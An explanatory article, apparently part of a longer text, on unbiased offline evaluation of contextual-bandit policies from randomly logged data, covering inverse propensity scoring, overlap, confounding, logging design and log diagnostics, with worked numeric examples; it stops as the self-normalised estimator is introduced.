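# Unbiased offline evaluation of a new policy from randomly logged bandit data, and the cost of discarding most of the log

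## What a bandit log shows and what it hides

Offline policy evaluation, or off-policy evaluation, estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records that a different rule produced. Websites use it to compare ways of choosing articles, adverts or search results before trying them on visitors. A hospital can use the same statistics to estimate how a new treatment guideline would have done. In all these cases, the log records only the outcome of the one option chosen at each visit.

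The standard model of such a system is the *contextual bandit*. A one-armed bandit is a slot machine, and a gambler who chooses one from a row learns only what that machine pays. "Contextual" means that the gambler gets some information before each pull. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, contrasts this with investing in shares. An investor sees the next day how every share moved, including the ones not bought, and can calculate exactly how any other portfolio would have done. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment never sees what the others would have done.

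### One page, K articles

Take a news site whose front page has one prominent slot and K articles that could fill it. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, described the Yahoo! front page this way. Each visit is one *event*:

1. A visitor arrives, and the site sees the *context* x: whatever it knows before choosing, such as the visitor's age group.
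2. The site chooses an *action* a, one of the K articles. Much of the literature says "arm" instead, after the slot machine.
3. The visitor clicks or does not, which gives the *reward* r: 1 for a click, 0 for none.

Every event has a full list of rewards r₁, …, r_K, one for each article the visitor could have seen at that moment. The site observes only the reward for the article it showed.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing. Write π(a | x) for the probability that policy π shows article a to a visitor with context x; a rule with no randomness puts probability 1 on a single article. The *value* of the policy is the average reward per event it would earn if the site deployed it:

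V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) rₐ ],

where E stands for the average over all visitors who might arrive. With clicks as rewards, this is the click-through rate. Suppose half the visitors are under 30 and click on article 3 8% of the time, while the older half click on article 1 4% of the time. A policy that shows article 3 to the young and article 1 to the rest has value 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.06.

The *logging policy* chose the articles in the log, and the *target policy* π is the new policy whose value we want to estimate. The *propensity* p is the probability with which the logging policy chose the article it showed.

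The theory assumes that each visitor, together with the hidden list of rewards, is drawn independently from the same distribution. It also assumes that showing an article to one visitor does not affect the next visitor. In Seldin's medical example, treating different patients fits the model, but giving one patient a series of treatments does not, because each treatment changes the patient's state before the next one.

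Real traffic only roughly fits the assumption that events are independent and come from a fixed distribution. Li, Chu and colleagues report in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2011) that on the Yahoo! page, old articles left the pool and new ones entered, the same people came back, and unlogged business rules sometimes forced an article into the slot. A visitor who has seen the same article several times is also probably less likely to click on it. When events depend on one another, an estimate may converge more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or not at all. If next month's visitors differ from last month's, an accurate estimate from last month's log still only measures how the policy would have performed last month.

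### Two ways around the log

The direct way to find V(π) is a live test, which serves π to a random share of visitors and averages their clicks. Each candidate needs a complete implementation. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which draws on work on adverts for the Bing search engine, estimates that each candidate also typically needs a couple of months of traffic. If the candidate is bad, real visitors see bad pages during the test.

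The other way is to build a simulator, a model of visitor behaviour that predicts whether a visitor would click on any given article. This takes a lot of work, and the model's errors directly affect the score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, thought the prediction errors of the best click models at the time were probably much larger than the improvements search engineers were trying to detect.

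### Eight events

Here is an invented log from a site that picked each of K = 3 articles with probability 1/3. A question mark stands for an unobserved reward.

| Event | Visitor x | Article shown a | Propensity p | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 30 | 2 | 1/3 | ? | 0 | ? |
| 2 | 30 or over | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | ? | ? |
| 3 | under 30 | 3 | 1/3 | ? | ? | 1 |
| 4 | 30 or over | 3 | 1/3 | ? | ? | 0 |
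| 5 | 30 or over | 2 | 1/3 | ? | 0 | ? |
| 6 | under 30 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | ? | ? |
| 7 | under 30 | 3 | 1/3 | ? | ? | 0 |
| 8 | 30 or over | 2 | 1/3 | ? | 1 | ? |

The table has 24 places for a reward, and 16 of them are empty. Logging more visitors does not help, because each new event adds one reward and two more empty places.

The average reward in the log is 3/8. This estimates how well a random choice among the three articles does, because the logged articles were chosen at random. The target policy from before shows article 3 to visitors under 30 and article 1 to everyone else. It matches the log at events 2, 3 and 7. At the other five events it would have shown a different article, and the reward for that article is one of the question marks.

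A model trained on the logged rewards can estimate the missing ones, but its estimates can be inaccurate for actions that rarely appear in the log. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) gives an extreme example in which one action appears a million times and another a hundred times. A model fitted for overall accuracy will predict the first action's reward well at the expense of the second, which may be the one the new policy picks.

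### How a non-random log misleads

Comparing articles by their average rewards in the log, and preferring the policy that shows the better one, is fair but noisy with a log like the one above. It can give the wrong order if somebody chose the logged actions for a reason. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with figures that Charig and colleagues published in 1986 on two treatments for kidney stones. We can treat these figures as a log with K = 2, where the context is the size of the stone and the reward is 1 for a success. The two policies are "surgery for everyone" and "the less invasive procedure for everyone".

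| Policy | Average in the log | Small stones | Large stones | Reweighted to all 700 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery for everyone | 78% (273/350) | 93% (81/87) | 73% (192/263) | 83% |
| Less invasive procedure for everyone | 83% (289/350) | 87% (234/270) | 69% (55/80) | 78% |

Surgery has a higher success rate than the less invasive procedure on both small and large stones. Its raw average is nevertheless five points lower, because doctors sent most of the easy cases to the less invasive procedure. The last column applies each treatment's two success rates to the actual mix of patients, 357 with small stones and 343 with large, and surgery then leads by about five points.

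Statisticians call stone size a *confounder* because it affects both the choice of action and the reward. The correction in the last column works only if stone size is the only confounder. If doctors also considered the patient's general health but didn't record it, the corrected figures could also be wrong. Personalised software creates the same problem by design. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, imagine a chatbot that gives more factual answers to people asking about homework. If those people are more engaged anyway, factual answers will be correlated with engagement in the log, but adding facts to answers about relationships may not increase engagement.

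A log can record every confounder and still not determine a new policy's value. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) proved this in *Exploration Scavenging* with an example in which two kinds of visitor arrive equally often. The site always shows article 1 to the first kind, who never click on it, and article 2 to the second kind, who always do. The target policy swaps the articles. If nobody would click after the swap, V(π) = 0, and if everybody would, V(π) = 1. The log is identical in both cases, so no method of analysis can distinguish them, even though the log records the full context and each article appears in half of it.

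### Randomisation and overlap

Suppose instead that the site draws the article at random, with probabilities that may depend on the recorded context x but on nothing else. Among visitors with the same x, those who saw article 1 and those who saw article 3 then differ only by chance. This covers the things nobody recorded too, since a random draw is unrelated to all of them. The clicks of the visitors who did see article 3 can therefore stand in for the missing clicks of those who did not:

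average of r among events with context x and action a = average of rₐ among all visitors with context x.

The log's remaining problem is that it contains some articles more often, and others less often, than π would have shown them. Because the propensities are known, weighting can correct this.

Randomness has to reach the right places. *Overlap* is the condition that the logging policy gives positive probability to every action the target policy might choose. Writing p(a | x) for the logging policy's probabilities:

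if π(a | x) > 0, then p(a | x) > 0, for every context x and action a.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) call this weak overlap in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Strong overlap requires p(a | x) > 0 for every action, whatever the target, so one log can be used to evaluate any policy, including those devised later. The eight-event log comes from a site with strong overlap. The swapped-articles site has no overlap with its target.

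When overlap fails, the part of V(π) about which the log holds no evidence is

E[ Σ π(a | x) rₐ ], with the sum over the actions for which p(a | x) = 0.

If the logging policy in the earlier example never showed article 3 to anyone under 30, the log can't be used to estimate 0.04 of the new policy's value of 0.06. The usual weighted average will converge to 0.02, and a log a thousand times longer will tend to bring the estimate closer to 0.02, not 0.06.

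Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, identify two common situations of this kind: a logging policy with no randomness, and an action that did not exist when the log was made. They propose borrowing logs from elsewhere, such as other hospitals that did use the treatment. This can work, but it replaces the missing data with an assumption about how similar the hospitals are.

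### Fixed policies and learning algorithms

So far π has been a *fixed policy*, one whose choice depends only on the current context. Many systems instead use a *learning algorithm*, whose choice also depends on the contexts, actions and rewards it has already seen. For example, a page might show whichever article has had the best click rate so far. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) calls these two kinds of policy stationary and nonstationary.

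Fixed policies and learning algorithms need different evaluation procedures, because a missing reward causes more trouble for a learning algorithm. If a fixed policy π disagrees with the log at event 1, that event yields no reward for π, but we still know what π would do at event 2. Now suppose a learning algorithm runs through the eight events and chooses article 1 first, but the log only has the result for article 2. The algorithm should update on whether the user clicked article 1, which nobody observed. Its choice at event 2 is therefore uncertain, and its later choices are even more so. The remedy is to replay the log and skip the events where the algorithm and the log disagree.

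A learning algorithm also has no single V(π), because its performance depends on how long it runs. The quantity to estimate is therefore its expected average reward over a stated number T of events. A single run can still give a poor estimate of this quantity. The 2011 paper by Li and colleagues gives a counterexample with two articles, one that everyone clicks on and one that nobody does. Visitors belong to one of two equally common types, and the algorithm uses the first visitor's type to choose which article to show to everyone. Its expected average reward is 0.5, but every run scores either 1 or 0, however long it is. For a fixed policy and independent events, the average reward converges to its expected value as the number of events grows.

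### Bias, variance and root mean squared error

An estimator is a recipe that turns a log into a number V̂, meant to be close to V(π). A different week of visitors and random draws would have given a different number, so the quality of the recipe is a matter of how V̂ behaves over all the logs that could have arisen:

- *Bias* is E[V̂] − V(π), the error that remains after averaging over all possible logs. An unbiased estimator has bias zero, which does not make any single estimate correct.
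- *Variance* is E[(V̂ − E[V̂])²], the spread of the estimates around their own average. Its square root is the standard deviation.
- *Root mean squared error* is the square root of E[(V̂ − V(π))²]. It combines the other two, since mean squared error equals bias² + variance.

For the usual estimators, variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of events in the log, but bias from a failure of overlap does not shrink. Which of two estimators is better can therefore depend on how much data there is. Suppose one has no bias and a standard deviation of 0.004, and the other has a bias of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.002. The biased estimator has the lower root mean squared error, 0.0028 against 0.004. With sixteen times as many events, both standard deviations fall to a quarter of their previous values, and the unbiased estimator has the lower error, 0.001 against about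 0.0021.

If 10,000 visitors in a live test see a policy with a 5% click rate, the average of their clicks is an unbiased estimate of that rate, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.0022. Even a live test of this size could not reliably tell a 5.0% policy from a 5.2% one.

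## Recording a log that can be used for evaluation

The basic way to score a policy from a log is to give each event an *importance weight*, w = π(a | x) / p, the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the propensity. The average of w × r over all n events is the *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) estimate of V(π). If the site showed an article with probability 1/10 and the target policy would certainly have shown it, a click on it counts ten times, to represent similar visitors who saw something else. Errors in the log distort the estimate, especially errors in small propensities. For an action the target policy would certainly choose, recording a propensity of 0.02 as 0.01 raises the weight from 50 to 100.

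### What each event must contain

A usable event has five parts:

- **The context x, as it stood when the site chose.** If the log stores a pointer to a visitor's profile and another process updates the profile, π will run on a different visitor from the one who came.
- **The available actions.** Articles come and go, and π can only choose from what was on offer. Without the list, nobody can work out π(a | x).
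- **The chosen action a.** This must be both what the random draw picked and what the visitor saw.
- **The propensity p of that action at that moment.** Recomputing it later requires the exact model version and the exact inputs.
- **The reward r.** It arrives after the other four, so the event needs an identifier to join them.

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, measured the effect of getting some of these wrong. They used a day's log from a Microsoft system they had built to choose stories for the MSN homepage. They split the log at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, put one error at a time into the training part, and trained a policy on it. They then compared the policy's estimated performance on the two parts. With a correct log, the two estimates agreed to within 5%.

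| Error | How they simulated it | Factor between the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action leaks into the context | Added a feature equal to 1 for the chosen article | 8.7 |
| Wrong propensity | Overrode 10% of the chosen actions | 3.0 |
| Deleted feature | Removed visitors' demographics | 2.4 |
| Uneven reward delays | Moved clicks on the top two articles ahead of the rest | 1.3 |
| Changed feature | Reset the browsing history in 20% of events | 1.2 |

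These factors combine damage to both training and scoring, so they do not apply directly to a fixed policy. But all five errors are easy to make, and the team had encountered the four data-collection errors in practice.

The wrong propensities came from editors' overrides. Suppose an editor has locked article 1 into the slot, and the draw picks article 7, which had probability 0.02. If the log records article 1 with p = 0.02, the visit gets a weight of 50 when evaluating a policy that chooses article 1, even though article 1 was certain to appear. Logging the draw and flagging the override avoids this error. If editors lock the slot regardless of what the draw picked, an analyst can drop the flagged events, and the estimate then applies to visits with an unlocked slot.

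Each event needs the same fixed waiting time before its reward is recorded. If events enter the log as soon as somebody clicks, articles that attract quick clicks look better than they are. MSN waited ten minutes for every event and recorded a reward of 0 if the user had not clicked by then.

The logging policy can change while the log is being recorded. MSN deployed a new model every five minutes, which is harmless if the log stores p for each event. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) states that the probabilities may depend on the current context and on everything observed up to the previous event, but the site must fix them before it draws the action.

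### How to randomise

The table compares some ways a site could choose among ten articles with click rates of 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1%, assuming its predictions of these rates are right.

| Logging policy | Click rate while logging | p, best article | p, second-best | p, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best article always | 6.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform for every visit | 3.0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
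| Uniform for 5% of visits, logging only those | 5.85% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best article, but a uniform draw 33% of the time | 5.0% | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| In proportion to predicted click rate | 3.7% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.033 |
| Uniform among the top three | 5.0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

A small uniform share affects few visits and is simple to use. A learning algorithm can replay it directly, whereas a non-uniform log first needs rejection sampling. But the uniform log has only a twentieth of the events. The site could instead log every visit with the overall probability of showing each article, which is 0.955 for the best article and 0.005 for each of the others. This makes the estimate much more precise for a policy that usually agrees with the current one, but it gains almost nothing for a policy that never shows the best article, because all the matching events still come from the same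 few random draws.

Showing the best article most of the time and a random one otherwise is called *epsilon-greedy*. If ε is the share of random draws, the smallest propensity is ε/K. Even with ε = 33%, MSN's system got over 25% more clicks than the editors' ordering in a two-week test on one segment of the page.

Sampling in proportion to predicted click rate loses more clicks in this example and has the same smallest propensity, but it gives the second-best article a propensity five times as high. This is useful if the policies to be tested are variations on a good one, since they will mostly pick articles near the top of the ranking.

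Li and colleagues used a cautious version of this in their 2014 search-engine study, where the system chose which corrections of a misspelt query to use. They always included the top candidate and added each of the others with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that rose with its score. They ran this on a small share of users for a week and collected about 15 million events. Each action is a whole set of candidates, so its propensity can be very small. If the draws are independent, a set whose four optional choices each had probability 0.1 has a propensity of 0.0001. And because the top candidate was always included, the log can't be used to evaluate a policy that would drop it.

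Very small propensities can make an estimate unreliable even when overlap holds. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) scored a uniformly random policy on a public log from the advertising company Criteo. The estimate was 44.7 ± 2.1 on one part of the log but 52.6 ± 18.7 on the other, because a single event there had an importance weight of 49,000. A site can prevent this by setting a minimum propensity when it collects the data.

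### When an action is missing from the log

Suppose the site logs with the policy in the last row of the table, which chooses uniformly among the top three articles. A new policy shows sports fans, who are half the visitors, a match report that the site's model ranks tenth. They would click on it 12% of the time. Everybody else gets the best article, which they would click on 6% of the time. The new policy's value is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.09.

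The log has no overlap with this policy for sports fans, so the IPS estimate converges to 0.03. A rival policy that shows everyone the second-best article is correctly estimated at 0.05 and so appears better. The IPS estimate doesn't reveal the problem, because a missing action and an action nobody clicks on both contribute zero.

Using zero for the missing rewards is pessimistic only if zero is the worst reward. Agarwal and colleagues mention an MSN model whose rewards were −1 and 0. If we code "no click" as −1 and "click" as 0, the covered half of the policy contributes 0.5 × (−0.94) = −0.47 and the missing half again contributes 0. Adding 1 to convert back gives a click rate of 53%. The policy's click rate would be 3%, the first estimate, if none of the sports fans clicked, and 53% if all of them did. We cannot narrow this range from the log without further assumptions.

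The average importance weight can show how much of the policy is missing from the log, because it converges to the share of the policy's choices that the log covers, which is 0.5 here.

Covering every action is not always the best use of a small log, because a tiny propensity adds variance. Douglas and colleagues proved that including an action is sure to reduce the mean squared error of IPS if its propensity is above

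1 / ( μ(a, x) × (n Pr(x) + 1) ),

where μ(a, x) is the action's average reward in context x and n Pr(x) is the expected number of events with that context. For an article with a 2% click rate and 10,000 visitors of the relevant kind, the threshold is about 0.005. Below it, the action may or may not be worth including. Leaving it out is a gamble on which policies people will want to test later.

### Designing the log for the policies to be tested

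If the designer knows nothing about the target policy or the rewards, uniform logging minimises the worst-case error, as Douglas and colleagues showed. Designers usually know more than that. If they know both π and the average rewards μ, the logging policy that minimises the variance of IPS is

p(a | x) ∝ π(a | x) × √μ(a, x).

The square root appears because an event with no click contributes zero to IPS whatever its weight. The large contributions come from clicks, so it helps to have higher propensities, and therefore smaller weights, where clicks are likely.

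For example, suppose two articles have click rates of 90% and 10%, and the target policy shows the better one only 10% of the time. Under the formula, the logging policy shows it 25% of the time. This gives a click rate of 30% during logging, compared with 18% under the target policy. The variance per event is also about 24% lower than if the site had run the target policy and averaged its clicks. Logging can therefore give visitors better articles and produce a more precise estimate than a live test of the same length. This advantage disappears when the target policy always makes the same choice in a given context, because the best logging policy is then the target policy itself.

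With several candidate policies, the formula replaces π(a | x) with the square root of the average of π(a | x)² over the candidates. In practice the designer has only predictions of μ, and very noisy predictions can produce a log worse than a uniform one. Douglas and colleagues recommend shrinking each prediction towards the average for its context. They use the noise in the predictions to derive how far to shrink them.

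The gains can be large when there are many actions. In one simulation with 10,000 actions, the target policy chose equally among the ten best. A uniform log matches one of those ten about once in 1,000 events. Logging equally among the ten actions ranked highest by noisy predictions gave the same accuracy from 1,000 events as uniform logging did from 100,000. The predictions in these simulations were good, however. A logging policy that concentrates on the wrong ten actions would rarely choose the same actions as the target policy.

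Many companies have logs from several past systems, each with its own logging policy. Suppose one system showed article 1 with probability 0.9, another with probability 0.1, and each contributed half the events. To evaluate a policy that always shows article 1, dividing each matching event's reward by its own system's propensity gives weights of 1.1 and 10. Dividing by the average propensity, 0.5, gives every matching event a weight of 2, and the average squared weight over the whole log falls from 5.6 to 2. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, build on earlier proofs that this pooling never increases the variance. Overlap then has to hold only for the pooled log, not for each system's log. The method requires every system's probability for each logged action, and it assumes all systems faced the same kind of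 visitors, which is doubtful if one ran in December and another in June.

Biswas and Zhu studied how to buy more data when the price per event differs between systems. Their algorithm repeatedly buys from the system expected to give the largest reduction, per unit of cost, in the variance of the estimate for the worst-estimated policy. At the largest budget in their three simulations, its error was within about 2% of the error of a plan made with full knowledge of the rewards. Buying only from the cheapest system gave roughly twice the error.

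When one log of n interactions is used to evaluate M policies, the bound that Agarwal and colleagues give on the largest error scales as √(log M / (p_min n)), where p_min is the smallest propensity. If M live tests split the same traffic instead, the bound scales as √(M log M / n). With 1,000 policies and p_min = 0.1, the bound for the log is about a tenth of the bound for the live tests, ignoring constants.

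The 1/p_min term is still a problem when K is large. Dragazis, Chen and Pacchiano (2026), in *Explore Once, Evaluate Many*, remove it by assuming that the average reward is a linear function of d known features of the context and action. They collect data with a mixture of the target policies, and choose the mixture in advance by checking what each policy would do on a sample of visitors. The number of rewards they need grows with log M and at most in proportion to d, however many actions there are. The guarantee no longer holds if the linear assumption is wrong.

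### When nobody recorded the propensities

Many existing logs have no propensities. An analyst can fit a model that estimates the probability that the old system would take each action in each context, and use that estimate as p. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a chatbot that gave advice based on data from wearable devices. Seven students had 350 exchanges with it and rated 280 of them. At each turn the chatbot could use a tool (web search, code or email) or none, and could answer concisely or in detail. Ozolcer and Bae fitted one model for the choice of tool and another for the style, and multiplied the two probabilities to get p.

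They reported these diagnostics:

- **Calibration error** of 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for style. This is the average gap between the predicted probability of a choice and how often the chatbot made it. A gap of 16 percentage points is serious when propensities are small: predicting 0.15 for a true 0.30 doubles the weight.
- **Weights above the cap of 50** in at most 0.29% of cases, or about one exchange in 350. This rules out a few enormous weights but does not establish overlap, since a choice the chatbot never made produces no weight at all.
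- **An AUC of 0.712** for predicting which exchanges users rated, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Users were therefore selective about what they rated, and the researchers corrected the satisfaction estimates for this.

They then estimated the value of four policies:

| Policy | Tool success and engagement | Satisfaction (z-score) | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
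| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool has the best combined score, but its interval overlaps all the others, and never using a tool does better on both components. The order reverses because the combined score gives tool success more weight for users with high health literacy. If the satisfaction z-scores average zero over the logged ratings, as z-scores normally do, all four policies have estimated satisfaction far below the chatbot's own. This includes always using a tool and never using one, even though the chatbot sometimes used a tool and sometimes didn't. That could happen if the chatbot was very good at choosing when to use a tool, but an error in the estimates seems at least as likely.

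Ozolcer and Bae also found that, among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations compared with never using one. With seven people in four groups, at least one group had no more than one person. The researchers warn that the sample is small and that the reconstructed propensities can bias the results.

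More data would not remove confounding from such a study, because the chatbot chose tools based on the conversation, while the fitted model used only a set of features. The estimate could therefore be wrong even if the propensities were perfectly calibrated.

In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) worked with much larger logs from tutoring software, one with nearly 3 million answers from 100,000 students. They fitted a separate logging policy for each round of exercises and compared several estimators to check reliability. Agreement between estimators that use the same fitted propensities is weak evidence of reliability, because errors in those propensities affect them all. The context is also a problem, because it estimates the student's ability from all their answers, including the answer to the current exercise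 and later ones, which no tutor could have known when choosing that exercise.

In some systems the propensity is hard even to define. On a large platform, the adverts that users see depend on several ranking models, an auction, filters and cached results. At Meta, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026, *Beyond IPS*) train a classifier to distinguish the adverts in the log from those that each candidate policy would show. From the classifier's probabilities, they estimate the ratio of each advert's frequency under the candidate to its frequency in the log. They use these ratios as weights when training a model to predict clicks, then use that model to score the policies. If too many of a candidate's adverts look unlike anything in the log, they test that candidate live instead.

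### Checks before scoring

Some errors in a log are detectable before anybody looks at a policy's score.

**Importance weights should average 1.** For any target policy with overlap, the expected weight is Σₐ p(a | x) × π(a | x) / p(a | x) = 1. In the eight-event log, the target policy matches three events with a weight of 3 each, so the average is 9/8. The standard error is 0.5, so this average is consistent with 1. In a log of a million events, an average of 1.125 would normally mean that the propensities are wrong.

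If the logged articles were chosen uniformly from K options, any policy that makes one definite choice per context should match the log on about 1/K of events. With K = 20 and a million events, we expect 50,000 matches, with a standard deviation of about 220. If there are 51,000, the choice was not uniform. Testing policies that always show the same article, one for each article, shows which articles are over-represented. Testing a policy that shows article 1 to younger users and article 2 to older users can reveal whether the choice depended on age.

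**Evaluating the logging policy on its own log should return its known reward.** If the analyst copies the logged propensities into π, every weight is 1 and the check cannot reveal an error in the weights. Running the old policy's code on the logged contexts makes the check useful, because the recomputed probabilities will differ from the logged ones if a feature has changed. The known reward should come from a separate count of clicks, such as the site's own traffic reports, because tests of the weights alone cannot detect missing clicks.

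Li and colleagues used two further tests on non-uniform logs. The first compares how often an action appears with the sum of its logged probabilities. The second computes, for a given action a*, the average of

- 1 / p(a* | x) over the events where the site chose a*, and
- 1 / (1 − p(a* | x)) over the events where it chose something else,

taking both kinds of event together in one average. The result should be close to 2. This requires the probability of a* at every event, so it is worth logging the probabilities of all K actions.

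The second test can find errors that the first misses. Suppose the log gives an article a probability of 0.1 for half the visitors and 0.9 for the other half, but a bug showed it to everybody with probability 0.5. The article appears in half the events, as expected. The second test gives 0.5/0.1 + 0.5/0.9, or about 5.6. Li and colleagues found faults in early versions of their own data collection with these tests, and considered such checks one of the most critical steps in offline evaluation.

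The tests miss some errors. A stricter method is to log the random number generator's seed for each event, so that an analyst can repeat the draw and confirm that it produces the logged action. The MSN system made each choice reproducible by deriving the seed from the event's identifier and storing the model version with every decision.

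## Scoring a fixed policy without bias

If a log passes these checks, we can use it to score a fixed policy. When the logging policy chose uniformly among the K actions, we can average the rewards of the events where the target policy chooses the logged action. For other logs, we need importance weights.

### The match average

Suppose the log is uniform and the target policy makes one definite choice, π(x), for each context. An event *matches* if the logged action is π(x). With T matches in the log, the match average is

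(sum of the rewards at the matching events) / T.

In the eight-event log, the policy that shows article 3 to visitors under 30 and article 1 to everyone else matches events 2, 3 and 7. Their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so the match average is 2/3.

This estimate is unbiased provided there is at least one match. The proof is short:

1. Take any event, with its context x and its full list of rewards r₁, …, r_K, including the hidden ones. The logging policy ignored all of these when it drew an action, so it picked π(x) with probability exactly 1/K.
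2. Since this probability is the same for every context and every list of rewards, matching events have the same distribution of contexts and rewards as all events.
3. The reward at a matching event is the reward of the action π would have chosen, so its expected value is V(π).
4. Events are independent, so this remains true once we know which events matched. For any set of at least one match, the average of the T rewards therefore has expected value V(π).

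If the target policy is random, we can draw an action from it at each event and check whether it matches the logged action. The probability of a match is Σₐ π(a | x) × 1/K, which is still 1/K, so the same proof applies.

A log with no matches gives no estimate. This happens with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, which is about 4% for eight events and three articles, and negligible for 1,000 events and twenty articles.

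Li and colleagues (2011) prove unbiasedness only for a procedure that reads an endless log until it has collected a chosen number of matches. In a finite log the number of matches is random, and they say the average "may not be" unbiased. For fixed policies, they prove instead that the error is very likely to be small, of order √(K V(π) / n). The argument above shows that this caution is unnecessary for a fixed policy, because its expected reward per event is the same whether T is 3 or 3,000.

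For a learning algorithm, the quantity that the match average estimates depends on the number of matches. Suppose an algorithm gets a 2% click rate on its first 100 visits, while it is still learning, and 6% after that. Its average is 5.2% over 500 visits and 5.96% over 10,000. A uniform log of 10,000 events with K = 20 actions has about 500 matches, so the match average will be around 5.2%. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) point out in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* that an algorithm replayed on a log of n events learns from only about n/K of them, whereas on the live site it would have learned from n.

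### Why the plain average fails on other logs

Suppose the site did not choose uniformly. Half its visitors are under 30, and it showed them article 3 with probability 0.5. It showed article 1 to older visitors with probability 0.1. The target policy is the same as before, with click rates of 8% on article 3 among the young and 4% on article 1 among the rest, so V(π) = 0.06. In a log of 10,000 events we expect these counts:

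| Visitors | Events | Propensity of π's choice | Matches | Clicks at matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 200 |
| 30 or over | 5,000 | 0.1 | 500 | 20 |

The match average is 220/3,000, or 7.3%, but the true value is 6%. The average is too high because young visitors, who click more, make up half the traffic but five-sixths of the matches. A longer log would bring the average closer to 7.3% rather than 6%.

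An error like this can change which policy looks best. If a rival policy had a true click rate of 6.5% and matched both age groups equally often, its match average would be correct, and it would wrongly rank second.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Counting each matching event 1/p times corrects this. Each click from a young visitor then counts twice and each click from an older one ten times, which gives 200 × 2 + 20 × 10 = 600 clicks from 10,000 events, or 6%.

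In general, this is the IPS estimate, with w = π(a | x) / p as before:

V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σ w r, with the sum over all n events.

To prove that it is unbiased, start with a single event. Hold its context and its full list of rewards fixed, and average over the logging policy's random draw:

(1) E[w r | x, r₁, …, r_K] = Σ p(a | x) × (π(a | x) / p) × rₐ, over the actions with p(a | x) > 0

(2) = Σ π(a | x) rₐ, over the actions with p(a | x) > 0

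(3) = Σ π(a | x) rₐ, over all K actions.

Then average over visitors, and over the n events in the log:

(4) E[w r] = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) rₐ ] = V(π)

(5) E[V̂_IPS] = (1/n) × n × V(π) = V(π).

Each assumption enters at a particular line:

- **Line 1 uses randomisation.** The chance of drawing action a is p(a | x) whatever the hidden rewards are. This would be false if the draw also depended on something unrecorded that affects clicks.
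- **Line 2 uses correct propensities.** The true probability p(a | x) cancels the recorded p only if they are equal.
- **Line 3 uses overlap.** Going from some of the actions to all K adds nothing to the sum only if π never chooses the missing ones.

Line 4 is the definition of V(π). Line 5 follows because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when events depend on one another.

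The proof requires no model of what visitors like and holds for a log of any length. It also holds when the logging policy changes as it learns, as long as new visitors still come from the same distribution. Dudík and colleagues include this case in their analysis.

On the eight-event log, the three matches each have a weight of 3, and the other five events have a weight of 0:

V̂_IPS = (3 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 8 = 0.75.

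The match average was 2/3. It differs from the IPS estimate because IPS in effect divides the two clicks by the expected number of matches, 8/3, while the match average divides them by the actual number, 3.

The idea comes from survey sampling. A statistical office that surveys half of all large firms and one in a hundred small ones can't just average the replies, because large firms are over-represented. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, Horvitz and Thompson (1952) derived an estimator that weights each unit by one over its probability of being in the sample, so each small firm counts a hundred times and each large firm twice. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that the result mattered because it established that a sample with unequal probabilities can give unbiased estimates, as long as the probabilities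 are known and none is zero. Hansen and Hurwitz had published a similar result in 1943 for samples that can include the same unit more than once.

A bandit log is a survey of this kind. The population is the 24 reward cells in the eight-event table, and the sample is the eight cells whose reward we know. A cell's propensity is the probability that it is in the sample. The requirement that these probabilities be "known and not zero" corresponds to correct propensities and overlap.

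### The self-normalised estimator

Adding a constant to every reward can change the IPS estimate by a different amount. In the eight-event log, recoding "click" from 1 to 0 and "no click" from 0 to −1 lowers every reward by 1, so the estimate should fall by 1, from 0.75 to −0.25. IPS instead gives (0 + 0 − 3)/8 = −0.375, a fall of 9/8, because the weights add up to 9 rather than 8.

The *self-normalised estimator* divides by the total weight instead of the number of events:

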